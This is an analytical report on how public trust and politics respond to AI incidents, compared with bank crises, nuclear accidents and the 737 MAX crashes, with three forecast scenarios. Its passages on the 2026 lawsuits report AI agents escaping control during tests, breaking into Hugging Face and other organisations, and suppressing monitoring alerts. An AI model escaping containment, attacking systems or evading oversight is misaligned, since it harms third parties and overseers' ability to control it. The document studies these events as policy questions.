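Dresdner Bank failed in the same crisis as Danatbank and lowered city incomes by about as much, but its presence did not bring the same surge in Nazi votes. General distrust of banks cannot easily explain this difference, since customers of both banks had seen their bank fail. Whom people blamed seems to explain it better. Nazi newspapers made a scapegoat of Danatbank's Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, and the mainstream press also wrote about him far more than about the heads of other banks. Danatbank's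 presence added about 6 points to the Nazi gain in cities that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914, compared with 1.9 points elsewhere.

The German study separates the effect of lost income from other effects fairly well, but it does not isolate the effect of lost trust. The effect that remains after accounting for income combines anger at the bank, fear for savings and greater receptiveness to propaganda. If each exposed city gained 2.9 extra points and just under half were exposed, the failure accounted for about 1.3 points of the average city's 17-point rise. This estimate leaves out any effect that the national panic had equally on every city, because a comparison between cities cannot detect it.

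### Whether anger leads to reform

Voters who punish a government after a crisis may make it harder for the next one to fix the problem. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013), in *Resolving Debt Overhang*, studied banking, currency, debt and inflation crises in 70 countries. In the five years after a banking crisis, the governing coalition's vote share was more than 6 points lower than in the five years before, from an average of 56%, and the opposition's was 8 points higher. This happened whether or not the government had been in office when the crisis began, so the shift was not only due to voters voting out the party in charge at the time.

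Surveys of about 250,000 people also found that fewer placed themselves in the political centre after three of the four kinds of crisis. The ideological distance between the main parties changed less consistently. The evidence that governments become weaker after crises is stronger than the evidence that parties move further apart.

The next step in the argument, that weak governments then fail to pass reforms, has much less support. Mian and colleagues used an International Monetary Fund index of financial rules, which combines seven kinds of policy into a score from 0 to 21. A change of 3 points counts as a large reform. Banking crises changed the score by an average of −0.13. But the index mainly measures how far a country has freed its financial markets, so governments that tightened controls would cancel out those that loosened them in the average. When Mian and colleagues counted big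 changes in either direction, the estimates for banking crises were small but too uncertain to show whether reform had stalled. They call this part of their evidence "less clear-cut", which seems right.

Their account of why reform might stall is still useful. After a crash, debt relief may help households with mortgages, but lenders would bear much of the cost. The households are numerous and scattered, while the banks are few and have lobbyists. Even if most voters are angry at the banks, the banks are better organised and may get the help unless someone can turn that anger into a bill.

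### How a disaster becomes a law

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied this process in *After Disaster* (1997), which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls a disaster a focusing event if it is sudden and fairly rare, harms an identifiable place or group (or reveals the risk of greater harm), and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. Such an event draws attention to a problem only briefly. A law is much more likely if a proposal already exists and an organised coalition is ready to push for it.

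Oil spills show all three. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for spills when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Environmental groups were already organised and draft bills were available, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later. Hurricanes do far more damage, but no comparable lobby pushes for prevention before they strike, and Congress tends to respond with relief money.

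The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the 2008 crisis, followed the same path. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 drew public attention, which had begun to fade by spring 2010. Regulators then sued Goldman Sachs for misleading investors, and five weeks later the Senate passed its version of the bill. President Obama signed the final law in July 2010.

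Some of the proposals were older than the crash. In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, called for an agency to protect people from dangerous loans, as other agencies protect them from dangerous toasters. Dodd-Frank created one, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The coalition, Americans for Financial Reform, included more than 200 consumer, labour and civil-rights groups and could work with a Democratic president and large Democratic majorities in Congress. Only three Republicans in each chamber voted for the final bill. Opponents had organised too, and car dealers, who arrange many loans, won an exemption from the bureau's supervision.

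Dodd-Frank also required regulators to write hundreds of detailed rules, and banks could lobby over each one after most of the public had stopped watching. In 2018 Congress loosened the law itself, with votes from both parties, by raising the asset threshold for automatic stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied for a higher threshold, was below the new one when it failed in 2023.

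The Federal Reserve's review of that failure concluded that the looser standards, and the less assertive supervision that came with them, had made the bank harder to supervise effectively. The original law might not have saved the bank, however. Even under the looser standards, the Federal Reserve could have applied tougher rules to the bank, and its stress tests then focused on severe recessions with falling interest rates, whereas the bank's losses came from rising rates. Still, the sequence suggests that a law's supporters have to stay organized after the anger that got it passed has faded, since eight years later the banks were still lobbying and the public was thinking about other things.

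### AI politics in 2026

Even before the July incident, most American voters wanted the government to lead on AI safety standards, while most adults doubted that it could regulate AI effectively. This combination is common in other fields. In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), the economists Aghion, Algan, Cahuc and Shleifer found that people in low-trust countries want more government control of business even when they think their officials are corrupt. They argue that people who expect businesses to cheat prefer a bad regulator to none. People who distrust regulators may therefore still support an AI law, though they may be less likely to support the agency that enforces it.

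By early December, the clearest official responses to the July 2026 incident relied on existing laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November. The complaint centres on the break-in at Hugging Face, which he alleges lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He accuses the company of breaking the state's law against unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which in law means interfering with rights that a whole community shares.

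Much of the case concerns honesty. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. If a court accepts this, it would be finding a failure of integrity, whereas OpenAI had described mainly technical failures. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices, as Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

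OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards.

The possible penalty depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. If the court counted only the 53 or more incidents that Bonta says OpenAI kept from the public, the total would be about $265,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled customers, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and the court to order changes in how the company operates,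 which may matter more than the fine.

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before the accident, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's admission. In October the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

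The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales, or $600 million for a firm with sales of $20 billion. But the act exempts research, and both companies' models broke out during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the act covers such cases. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, Europe will have strict rules for AI products but a gap in its rules for research, where these accidents happened.

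Other political pressure on AI companies has little to do with July, as the dates show.

| Development | When | Connection with the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Americans' net trust in AI brands falls | October 2025 to April 2026 | None, because it came first |
| Opposition to local data centres rises | Between surveys in February–March and June–July 2026 | Almost certainly none, because interviews ended before OpenAI's admission |
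| EU gains power to fine AI companies | 2 August 2026 | None, because the EU had set the date earlier |
| European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic | October 2026 | Direct, together with Anthropic's failures |
| California sues OpenAI | November 2026 | Direct |

Opposition to data centres is the biggest change in opinion in this list, and it probably has more to do with noise, water use and electricity bills than with trust. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI have a grievance even if the company keeps every promise. These complaints resemble the lost income in the German study, and better safety testing would not address them.

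A politician who wants to regulate dangerous AI models can win votes from people who mainly worry about their power bills, just as civil-rights groups and trade unions joined the campaign for Dodd-Frank for their own reasons. But the resulting law may deal with the concern that has the most organised supporters. A ban on new data centres in one county, for example, would not reduce anyone's risk from a badly run AI test.

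Surveys could separate the two sources of anger the way Doerr and colleagues separated cities. If jobs and bills drive opposition, it should have risen most where companies plan data centres or employers have cut staff, and it should not have jumped after 22 July. If the break-in matters, distrust should also have grown in places with no planned data centres or staff cuts. No published poll includes this comparison.

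The lawsuit and the European inquiries also show that officials can act before public trust falls. YouGov's polls had not found a fall by late July. The break-in was a weak focusing event by Birkland's definition, because officials and specialists learned far more about it than ordinary people did. Prosecutors and regulators can act on that knowledge under existing powers, but a new law needs a legislative majority, which would probably require much wider attention.

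### Correction or overreaction

The best argument for backlash is that customers do little to discipline an AI company, because a failure like the July break-in doesn't harm the company's own users. Courts and regulators can act for people who have no subscription to cancel, and they can force a company to hand over information. If Bonta's figures are right, the public learned about more than 50 further losses of control only because the state investigated.

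The law professor John Coffee makes a broader version of this case in a 2012 article on Dodd-Frank. He argues that investors and taxpayers are too scattered to match the financial industry's lobbying in normal times, so they win only right after a crisis. Reforms postponed until the crisis has passed may never be enacted, and even those enacted in time soon begin to weaken. The 2018 loosening of Dodd-Frank fits his account well.

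Critics reply that a law passed in a hurry often contains whatever proposals its sponsors already had. Those proposals make the law possible, but they may not fit the disaster that prompted it. The law professor Roberta Romano made this argument in 2005 about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. She found that several of its corporate governance rules were old proposals, and that most existing research gave little reason to expect them to work.

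The blame may also fall on the wrong people. German voters in 1932 were responding to a real bank failure, and the party that gained from it blamed Jews. No evidence suggests that Danatbank had lent more carelessly than the other big banks. That is an extreme case, and the AI lawsuits target the companies whose models did the damage. But the public could still direct its anger at the best-known company and overlook others with equally weak controls. OpenAI's complaint is fair on this point.

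Backlash can also discourage candour. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A rival's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to publish less. But the complaint also faults OpenAI for saying too little, citing an alleged gap between 80 incidents and 27. A ruling based on that gap would reward openness, whereas one that relied mostly on what OpenAI had volunteered would probably lead other companies to disclose less.

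Romano prefers that laws made in a crisis expire after a few years unless the legislature, with better evidence by then, renews them. Coffee's history suggests that the industry would lobby over the renewal while the public stayed out of it. For AI, whether a rule should expire may depend on its type. Detailed technical requirements, such as how to isolate a model during a hacking test, will go out of date quickly and ought to expire or face regular review. The power to inspect laboratories and demand incident records will stay useful however the technology changes, and a company with something to hide would most want that power to expire.

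## How trust in AI might respond to a major incident

The July 2026 break-in is the closest precedent for a major AI incident, but it harmed no ordinary users, so predicting how people would react to something worse requires evidence from other industries. Banks have the longest record, but they differ from AI companies in ways that change the prediction.

### Where the bank comparison holds and where it fails

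| | Banks | AI companies | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can customers inspect the institution? | No | No | Yes |
| Does trust fall most where people suffer harm? | Yes, as in Cyprus | Probably | Probably |
| Does one failure hurt similar firms? | Yes | Yes, in experiments | Yes |
| Does a customer who leaves shrink what is left for others? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the state guarantee customers against loss? | Yes, up to a limit | No | No |
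| How many people had confidence before the failure? | 57% in the median hard-hit country | At most 41% of Americans | No |
| How long between major failures? | Often decades in one country | Perhaps months | Probably not |

Users are unlikely to run on an AI company, because a chatbot works just as well after others leave. Lenders might, for the same reason depositors do in Diamond's model of bank runs. Suppose an AI company has borrowed $10 billion in short-term loans and spent it on data centres. The centres are worth $15 billion while the company runs them but would bring in only $7 billion in a hurried sale. If every lender renews, all of them eventually get their money back. If every lender demands repayment at once, the first 70% are repaid in full and the last 30% get nothing, so a lender who expects the others to demand repayment should do so first.

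Shareholders are a milder threat, because someone who sells a share takes no money out of the company. But a company that pays for its computing by selling new shares would raise less money after a scandal. An AI company could therefore collapse while most of its users still liked the product. Businesses that depended on it would have to find a replacement quickly, which would probably cause a second loss of trust.

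AI has no equivalent of the guarantee that bank depositors can receive, and this matters most in the first days after an incident. In March 2023 the US government was able to calm Silicon Valley Bank's depositors over a weekend by promising them their money. A compensation fund for victims of AI failures could repay financial losses, but it could not bring back the dead or make a chatbot's next answer correct. A government's fastest response would probably be to take the product out of use, as aviation regulators have done with aircraft.

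Low initial trust limits how far trust can fall. It also means that a return to the old level would be a modest achievement.

### Nuclear power after accidents

Nuclear power resembles AI more closely than banking does in some respects. In 1979 it was a fairly new technology that few people could judge for themselves. Private companies ran it under a public regulator, and an accident could harm people who had never chosen to use it. On 28 March that year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania leaked radiation, with no apparent harm to anyone's health.

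Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the polling firm Harris had been asking Americans whether they favoured building more nuclear plants. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls written soon after the accident, reports that supporters led opponents by 26 points before it and by 1 point just after it. The lead was back to 19 points by August, once the story had left the headlines. After the official commission on the accident published its report in late October, two polls found more opponents than supporters. By January 1980 supporters led by 12 points.

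A change in one side's lead overstates how many people changed their minds, because the lead moves two points for every person in a hundred who switches sides. If 12 or 13 people in every hundred switch, the lead drops by about 25 points.

Views on safety hardly changed after Three Mile Island. The week after the accident, 30% of people called nuclear plants "not so safe", 2 points more than in October 1978. Resources suggests two reasons. The accident was ambiguous, since some people saw that the emergency systems had worked and others thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe. Opinion had also turned before the accident. In October 1978, 56% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own community, and almost the same share did just after the accident. Trust in AI had likewise been falling for months before July 2026.

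People judged the company more harshly than the regulator. Majorities in several polls thought the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, had hidden the danger from the public, while 44% rated the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's performance positively and 41% negatively.

Nearly everyone in the United States knew about the accident, and Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports that 97% of French people had heard of it too. The break-in at Hugging Face got far less attention, which may be the main reason opinion moved so much less in 2026.

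It is hard to say when the effect of Three Mile Island ended. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* dates the lasting drop in support for new plants to three years after the accident, when the energy crisis had passed and few people saw a need for more reactors. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that the researcher Rosa analysed 26 years of polls and found that much of the opposition in the early 1980s grew alongside the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe. He thought the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had little effect. Support never clearly recovered. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* put it at 45% in 1999, 10 points lower than in 1989. Forty years after the accident, Gallup (2019) found 49% of Americans in favour and 49% opposed.

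The Fukushima disaster, which began in Japan in March 2011, shows how much distance from a disaster affects public opinion. Ramana (2011) cites CBS News polls in which American approval of new reactors fell from 57% in 2008 to 43% just after the disaster began. GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011), which describes a survey of 23 countries, reports that by that summer the disaster had had little effect on opinion in Britain and the United States. The GlobeScan survey and the CBS polls used different questions. The two CBS polls were also three years apart, so other events may account for part of the 14-point fall.

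A later Ipsos MORI poll, reported by NS Energy, found that support for nuclear energy had risen since April 2011 in 21 of 24 countries. In the United States, 66% supported it, and the net change was +36. If "net" means supporters minus opponents, American support rose 18 points from about 48% just after the Fukushima disaster. Japan's net figure fell a further 10 points.

Japan also had the strongest political reaction. Its 54 operating reactors had produced about 30% of its electricity. According to ERIA, an economic research institute for East Asia, the chairman of a nuclear regulator set up after the accident had them suspended one after another. *Nuclear Energy and Public Opinion*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reports that opponents of nuclear energy still outnumbered supporters in Japan in 2023. They also did in Spain and Brazil, which had no comparable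 accident, so Fukushima may not be the whole explanation for Japan.

### Flyers after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people and led regulators around the world to ground the aircraft. Many people would call this an integrity failure. According to MPR News' *737 Max scandal cuts Boeing's once rock-solid image* (2019), Boeing officials had known about flaws in the aircraft's systems before the crashes and appeared to have played down safety concerns.

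Flyers expressed more reluctance to fly on the Boeing 737 MAX than they seemed likely to act on. ThePrint reported a survey by the bank UBS in which 70% would hesitate to book a flight on the aircraft, and another survey in which more than 40% would accept more expensive or less convenient flights to avoid it. About 8% of flyers said they would never fly on the MAX, but UBS's questions about how people book suggested that only about 3% were likely to act on it, according to AVweb's *Flying Public Has Mixed View Of The 737 MAX*.

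This is probably because few travellers check the type of aircraft. In a survey of American adults by Ipsos (2019), 57% said price was the most important consideration when buying a ticket and 3% said the aircraft's maker or model. AI users may behave similarly, particularly when a bank or hospital offers a chatbot without saying which company's model it uses.

The crashes also seem to have had little effect on what Americans thought of airlines. In May 2019, half said that airlines put profit before safety, almost the same share as in April 2018, before either crash (Global News). The share was 43% in December 2020 (Ipsos, 2020).

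By then, the share of people familiar with the crashes had fallen from about half to 39%, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. fliers less familiar with Boeing 737 MAX crashes two years on*. But when pollsters reminded people of the aircraft's safety problems, 57% said they were unlikely to fly on it. Only 26% said they were likely to fly on it right away, and 37% once it had been back in the air for six months. Some of the apparent recovery therefore came from people forgetting, and another accident could undo it.

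In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight over Oregon. Value the Markets' *AP-NORC Poll* found that about seven in ten Americans still considered air travel safe, although only about two in ten had a great deal of confidence that airlines maintained their planes properly. Flying has a long safety record, and most travellers can weigh one accident against many uneventful trips. AI agents do not yet have a long safety record or a public with much uneventful experience of using them.

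### A model in which trust and controversy feed each other

After Three Mile Island, support for nuclear power fell a second time when the official report came out, so one controversy can lead to another. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models this process mathematically and examines whether trust returns to its usual level after a shock or keeps moving away from it.

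The full model describes many people who influence each other. The version for one person needs only two quantities, her trust in the AI systems that public bodies use and the amount of controversy she perceives. Each is measured as a gap from its usual level:

next trust gap = a × trust gap + b × controversy gap

next controversy gap = α × trust gap + (β + γ) × controversy gap

The coefficient a is how much of a change in trust carries over into the next period, and b is the effect of controversy on trust, which is negative. The coefficient β is how strongly controversy leads to more controversy, γ is how slowly people forget, and α is the effect of trust on controversy. In matrix form, the system is [[a, b], [α, β+γ]].

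An eigenvalue of this matrix is a factor by which some combination of the two gaps grows or shrinks each period. Every shock fades if the largest eigenvalue is below 1 in size. To find the boundary, note that each eigenvalue λ satisfies

(a − λ) × (β + γ − λ) = α × b

If a = 0.8, b = −0.1 and α = 0.1, setting λ to 1 gives 0.2 × (1 − (β + γ)) = −0.01, so β + γ = 1.05. The other eigenvalue is then 0.85, which is too small to make shocks grow. Shocks therefore die out when β + γ is below 1.05 and grow when it is above.

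Trust can keep falling after an incident even in a stable system. If β + γ is 0.9 and an incident raises controversy by 1 unit, trust is 0.10 lower after one period, 0.17 lower after two and about 0.26 lower after six, when it starts to recover. By then, more than half of the extra controversy has gone. Confidence in banks also reached its lowest point several years after the crash, though many other models would produce a similar delay.

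The model's most useful implication for a forecast is that a single incident, however large, cannot make a stable system unstable. Only a change in a, b, α, β or γ can do that. For example, β rises if newspapers and prosecutors begin to uncover a new scandal each time they look into an old one. Lai and colleagues also conclude that high trust can be fragile and low trust stable, because the level of trust does not appear in the matrix.

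Lai and colleagues' assumption that α is positive is doubtful. It means that higher trust leads to more controversy, so a loss of trust calms things down. They argue that people who expect near-perfect automation pay attention and react strongly when it fails, but they call the assumption a modelling choice, not an empirical finding. The opposite is at least as plausible, because journalists and prosecutors tend to look harder at a company they distrust, and people who already suspect it of lying will treat a small error as further proof.

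Changing only the sign of α moves the boundary from 1.05 to 0.95. The table gives the size of the largest eigenvalue in each case, and shocks grow when it is above 1.

| β + γ | Trust raises controversy (α = 0.1) | Trust lowers controversy (α = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

When β + γ is 1.00, a shock eventually halves about every seven periods if the sign is positive and doubles about every seventeen if it is negative. The sign therefore determines whether the system recovers or collapses, and nobody has measured it for AI.

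The other numbers do not come from data either. Lai and colleagues chose them for illustration, ran simulations with five or ten people, and say that the model must be fitted to surveys or social-media records before it is used for prediction. The model's time periods have no fixed length, so it cannot show whether recovery takes months or decades. Because the model is linear, trust can fall without limit when the system is unstable, whereas real trust would stop at some floor. The forecasts below borrow the idea that repeated controversy is a different kind of danger from one big shock, but use none of the model's numbers.

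### Three scenarios

The forecasts start from the February 2026 answers in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). In that survey, 59% of respondents had little or no confidence in AI companies and 67% had little or no confidence in the government as their regulator, so at most 41% and 33% had some confidence. In the table, "fall" means the largest drop, in percentage points, in each of the two shares with some confidence after an incident, and "recovery" means a return to the level before it. Each cell gives a best estimate with a range in brackets.

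| | A: no public victims | B: many deaths or large losses | C: repeated failures with concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: fall | 1 (0–12) | 14 (10–21) | 21 (14–33) |
| Developers: years to recover | Under 1 (0–2) | 10 (6–15) | 20 (13 to over 40) |
| Developers: political response | Lawsuits and inquiries under existing laws | Suspension of the product within weeks; new national law in 2 years (1–3) | Prosecutions; legal limits on training or release 1 year after exposure (1 month to 2 years) |
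| Regulators: fall | 1 (0–6) | 7 (0–12) | 12 (0–17) |
| Regulators: years to recover | Under 1 (0–2) | 4 (1–10) | 9 (4–15) |
| Regulators: political response | Hearings, no new powers | New powers or a new agency, in the same law | New agency with power to inspect laboratories |

These are rough judgements for the United States. Only the best estimate for developers in scenario A comes from polls about AI, and the rest come from evidence about banks, reactors and aircraft. In countries where people trust AI more, such as India, trust has further to fall.

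### Scenario A: no public victims

This scenario is a repeat of July 2026, in which an AI system does something alarming but the known victims are technology firms. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the break-in "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack*, 2026), but YouGov's polls found no loss of trust in AI. The polls would probably have detected a fall of more than about 3 points, so the best estimate is a fall of 1 point, which would be invisible in practice. In Gallup's polling, the share of adults under 30 with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year, without any comparable disaster.

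The top of the range, 12 points, comes from Three Mile Island, which also caused no visible injuries but which almost everyone heard about. Recovery could take up to two years, because supporters of nuclear power had regained only about half of their lost lead nine months after the accident. For regulators, the top of the forecast range is roughly half as large, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was judged much less harshly than the company that ran the reactor. The size of that reduction is a guess.

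The July case is also the basis for the political forecast. The European Commission sent its questions within three months of the admission, and California sued within four. Both used powers they already had.

This forecast would be wrong if, after another incident without public victims, the share of people with little or no confidence in AI companies rose above 71%, or if it was still clearly higher two years later in both parties. It would also be wrong if Congress passed a federal law mainly because of such an incident.

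### Scenario B: many deaths or large losses

In this scenario, an AI system kills many Americans or wipes out many Americans' savings in a single event, and the company responsible cooperates with investigators. Past losses of confidence in banks are the best guide to how far trust would fall. Confidence in banks fell by 35% of its earlier level in the median hard-hit country and by about half in the United States. Applying those proportions to the 41% of Americans with some confidence in AI companies gives falls of 14 and 21 points. The low end of the range, 10 points, comes from Fukushima. American approval of new reactors was a quarter lower after that accident than in 2008, and a quarter of 41% is about 10 points. A disaster in the United States should reduce trust by at least that much.

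Trust in AI companies may not fall by the same proportion as confidence in banks did. The people who still trust AI companies after years of bad news could be unusually loyal, which would make the fall smaller. If trust instead fell by as many points as confidence in banks did in the median country, the loss would be 20 points, near the top of the range.

The estimated recovery time is based on how fast trust in banks recovered after the 2008 crash. Regaining 14 points at 2.4 points a year takes about six years, and the median recovery began four years after the crash, for a total of about ten years. The low end of the range, about six years, assumes a smaller fall, an earlier low and the Irish pace of recovery. The high end, about fifteen years, assumes a larger fall and the American pace. Americans' trust could recover much faster if the victims lived abroad, as it did after Fukushima.

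Trust in regulators is harder to forecast because it depends heavily on who is president. Democrats' doubts rose 20 points between 2024 and 2026, which is more than the effect predicted here. The fall for regulators could be zero, since average confidence in American institutions did not fall while confidence in banks collapsed. If regulators lost the same proportion of trust as banks did in the median country, the fall would be 12 points. The recovery estimate is four years, or one presidential term, because a new president would probably restore one party's confidence immediately, whatever the regulator had done.

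The first political response would be to stop people from using the product. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX the same month as its second crash, and it stayed out of American commercial service for about 21 months. A government could order an AI company to shut down a model that runs on the company's own computers, but the company couldn't shut down copies that thousands of people had already downloaded.

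A law would come later. Congress took 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill and 22 months after the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Both cases are well known because they led to laws, so the estimate of two years is probably too confident. The Associated Press reported in October that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development for fear that China would gain an advantage, and that few Americans think either party handles the issue better. But *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten adults want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. A disaster would give those people a reason to vote on the issue, and neither party has a clear lead on it yet.

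The public would more likely favor a pause than a ban. After Three Mile Island, 67% to 75% of Americans approved of a temporary halt to new nuclear plants until safety questions were answered, but only 15% to 20% wanted to close every plant for good. Americans also want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to a September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Extreme parties would be likely to make gains only if the disaster set off a financial crisis.

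The forecast of a fall in confidence would be wrong if the share of people with little or no confidence in AI companies stayed below 69% for two years after such a disaster. The forecast of a slow recovery can be tested before ten years are up, because confidence would have to rise by more than about 3.6 points a year, the Irish pace, to recover clearly faster than forecast. The political forecast would be wrong if three years passed without a new national law.

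### Scenario C: repeated failures with concealment

In this scenario, several serious failures occur within a few years at more than one company, and investigators find that executives knew of the danger and hid it. Many voters would readily believe these findings. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, wrote that most American voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's best interests.

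The lower end of the range for developers, 14 points, is the median fall for banks. The best estimate, 21 points, is the American fall, which took place over years of further scandals. The upper end, 33 points, is based on Cyprus, where confidence in banks fell from 58% to 11%. Using Spain, where confidence fell by about three-quarters between 2009 and 2014 amid repeated shocks, would give a similar figure.

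If major incidents recurred every few years, trust would not have time to recover fully between them. Suppose each incident removes 35% of existing confidence, which then recovers by 2.4 percentage points a year. With an incident every three years, the share of people with some confidence in AI companies would fall from 41% to 27%, recover to 34%, fall to 22%, recover to 29% and fall to 19%. It would eventually cycle between about 13% and 21%. This calculation optimistically assumes that recovery starts immediately, whereas confidence in banks took several years to begin rising.

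The main reason to expect a smaller fall in trust is that accusations of concealment tend to hurt the accused firm more than its industry. Most Americans thought Metropolitan Edison had hidden the danger at Three Mile Island, yet supporters of new reactors still outnumbered opponents by January 1980. Passengers also kept trusting air travel after Boeing's conduct became public. Trust in the AI industry might hold up in the same way if only one company had lied. The forecast assumes that several had, because customers then could not solve the problem by switching companies.

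Recovery would be very slow. American confidence in banks took 13 years to return after the savings and loan crisis, and it had still not returned 17 years after the 2008 crash. Supporters of nuclear power outnumbered opponents by two to one in October 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident. Forty years after the accident, the two groups were only equal in size, although other events clearly contributed. The best estimate is 20 years, but it is based on little more than the assumption that recovery would take longer than the 17 years American banks had already gone without recovering.

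For regulators, the effect on trust would depend largely on who exposed the concealment. An agency that found it through its own inspections might lose no trust and could even gain some. If a journalist or whistleblower found it after the agency had approved the product, people would have good reason to think the inspectors were useless, as the clients of honest advisers may have thought about the SEC after Madoff. The estimate of 12 points corresponds to the proportion of trust that banks lost in the median country, and 17 points to the proportion that American banks lost. At the pace of the banks' recovery, regaining 12 points would take about nine years, including the delay before recovery starts. The shortest recovery in the range is again one presidential term.

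The political response could come faster than in scenario B because earlier failures would already have produced draft bills and active campaigners. The range's lower end of one month is based on the five weeks between the lawsuit against Goldman Sachs and the Senate's vote on Dodd-Frank. Prosecutions are likely because prosecutors can explain concealment to a jury, but not a model's unexpected behaviour.

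The forecast would be wrong if the share of people with little or no confidence in AI companies stayed below 73% after a second concealed failure, or returned to its starting level within ten years. Polls could also test whether concealment matters. If two companies caused similar harm, and one admitted it at once while the other hid it until investigators found out, the second should lose far more trust. If both lost the same amount, scenario C would need no separate forecast, and its numbers should be close to those for a series of failures that companies admitted at once.
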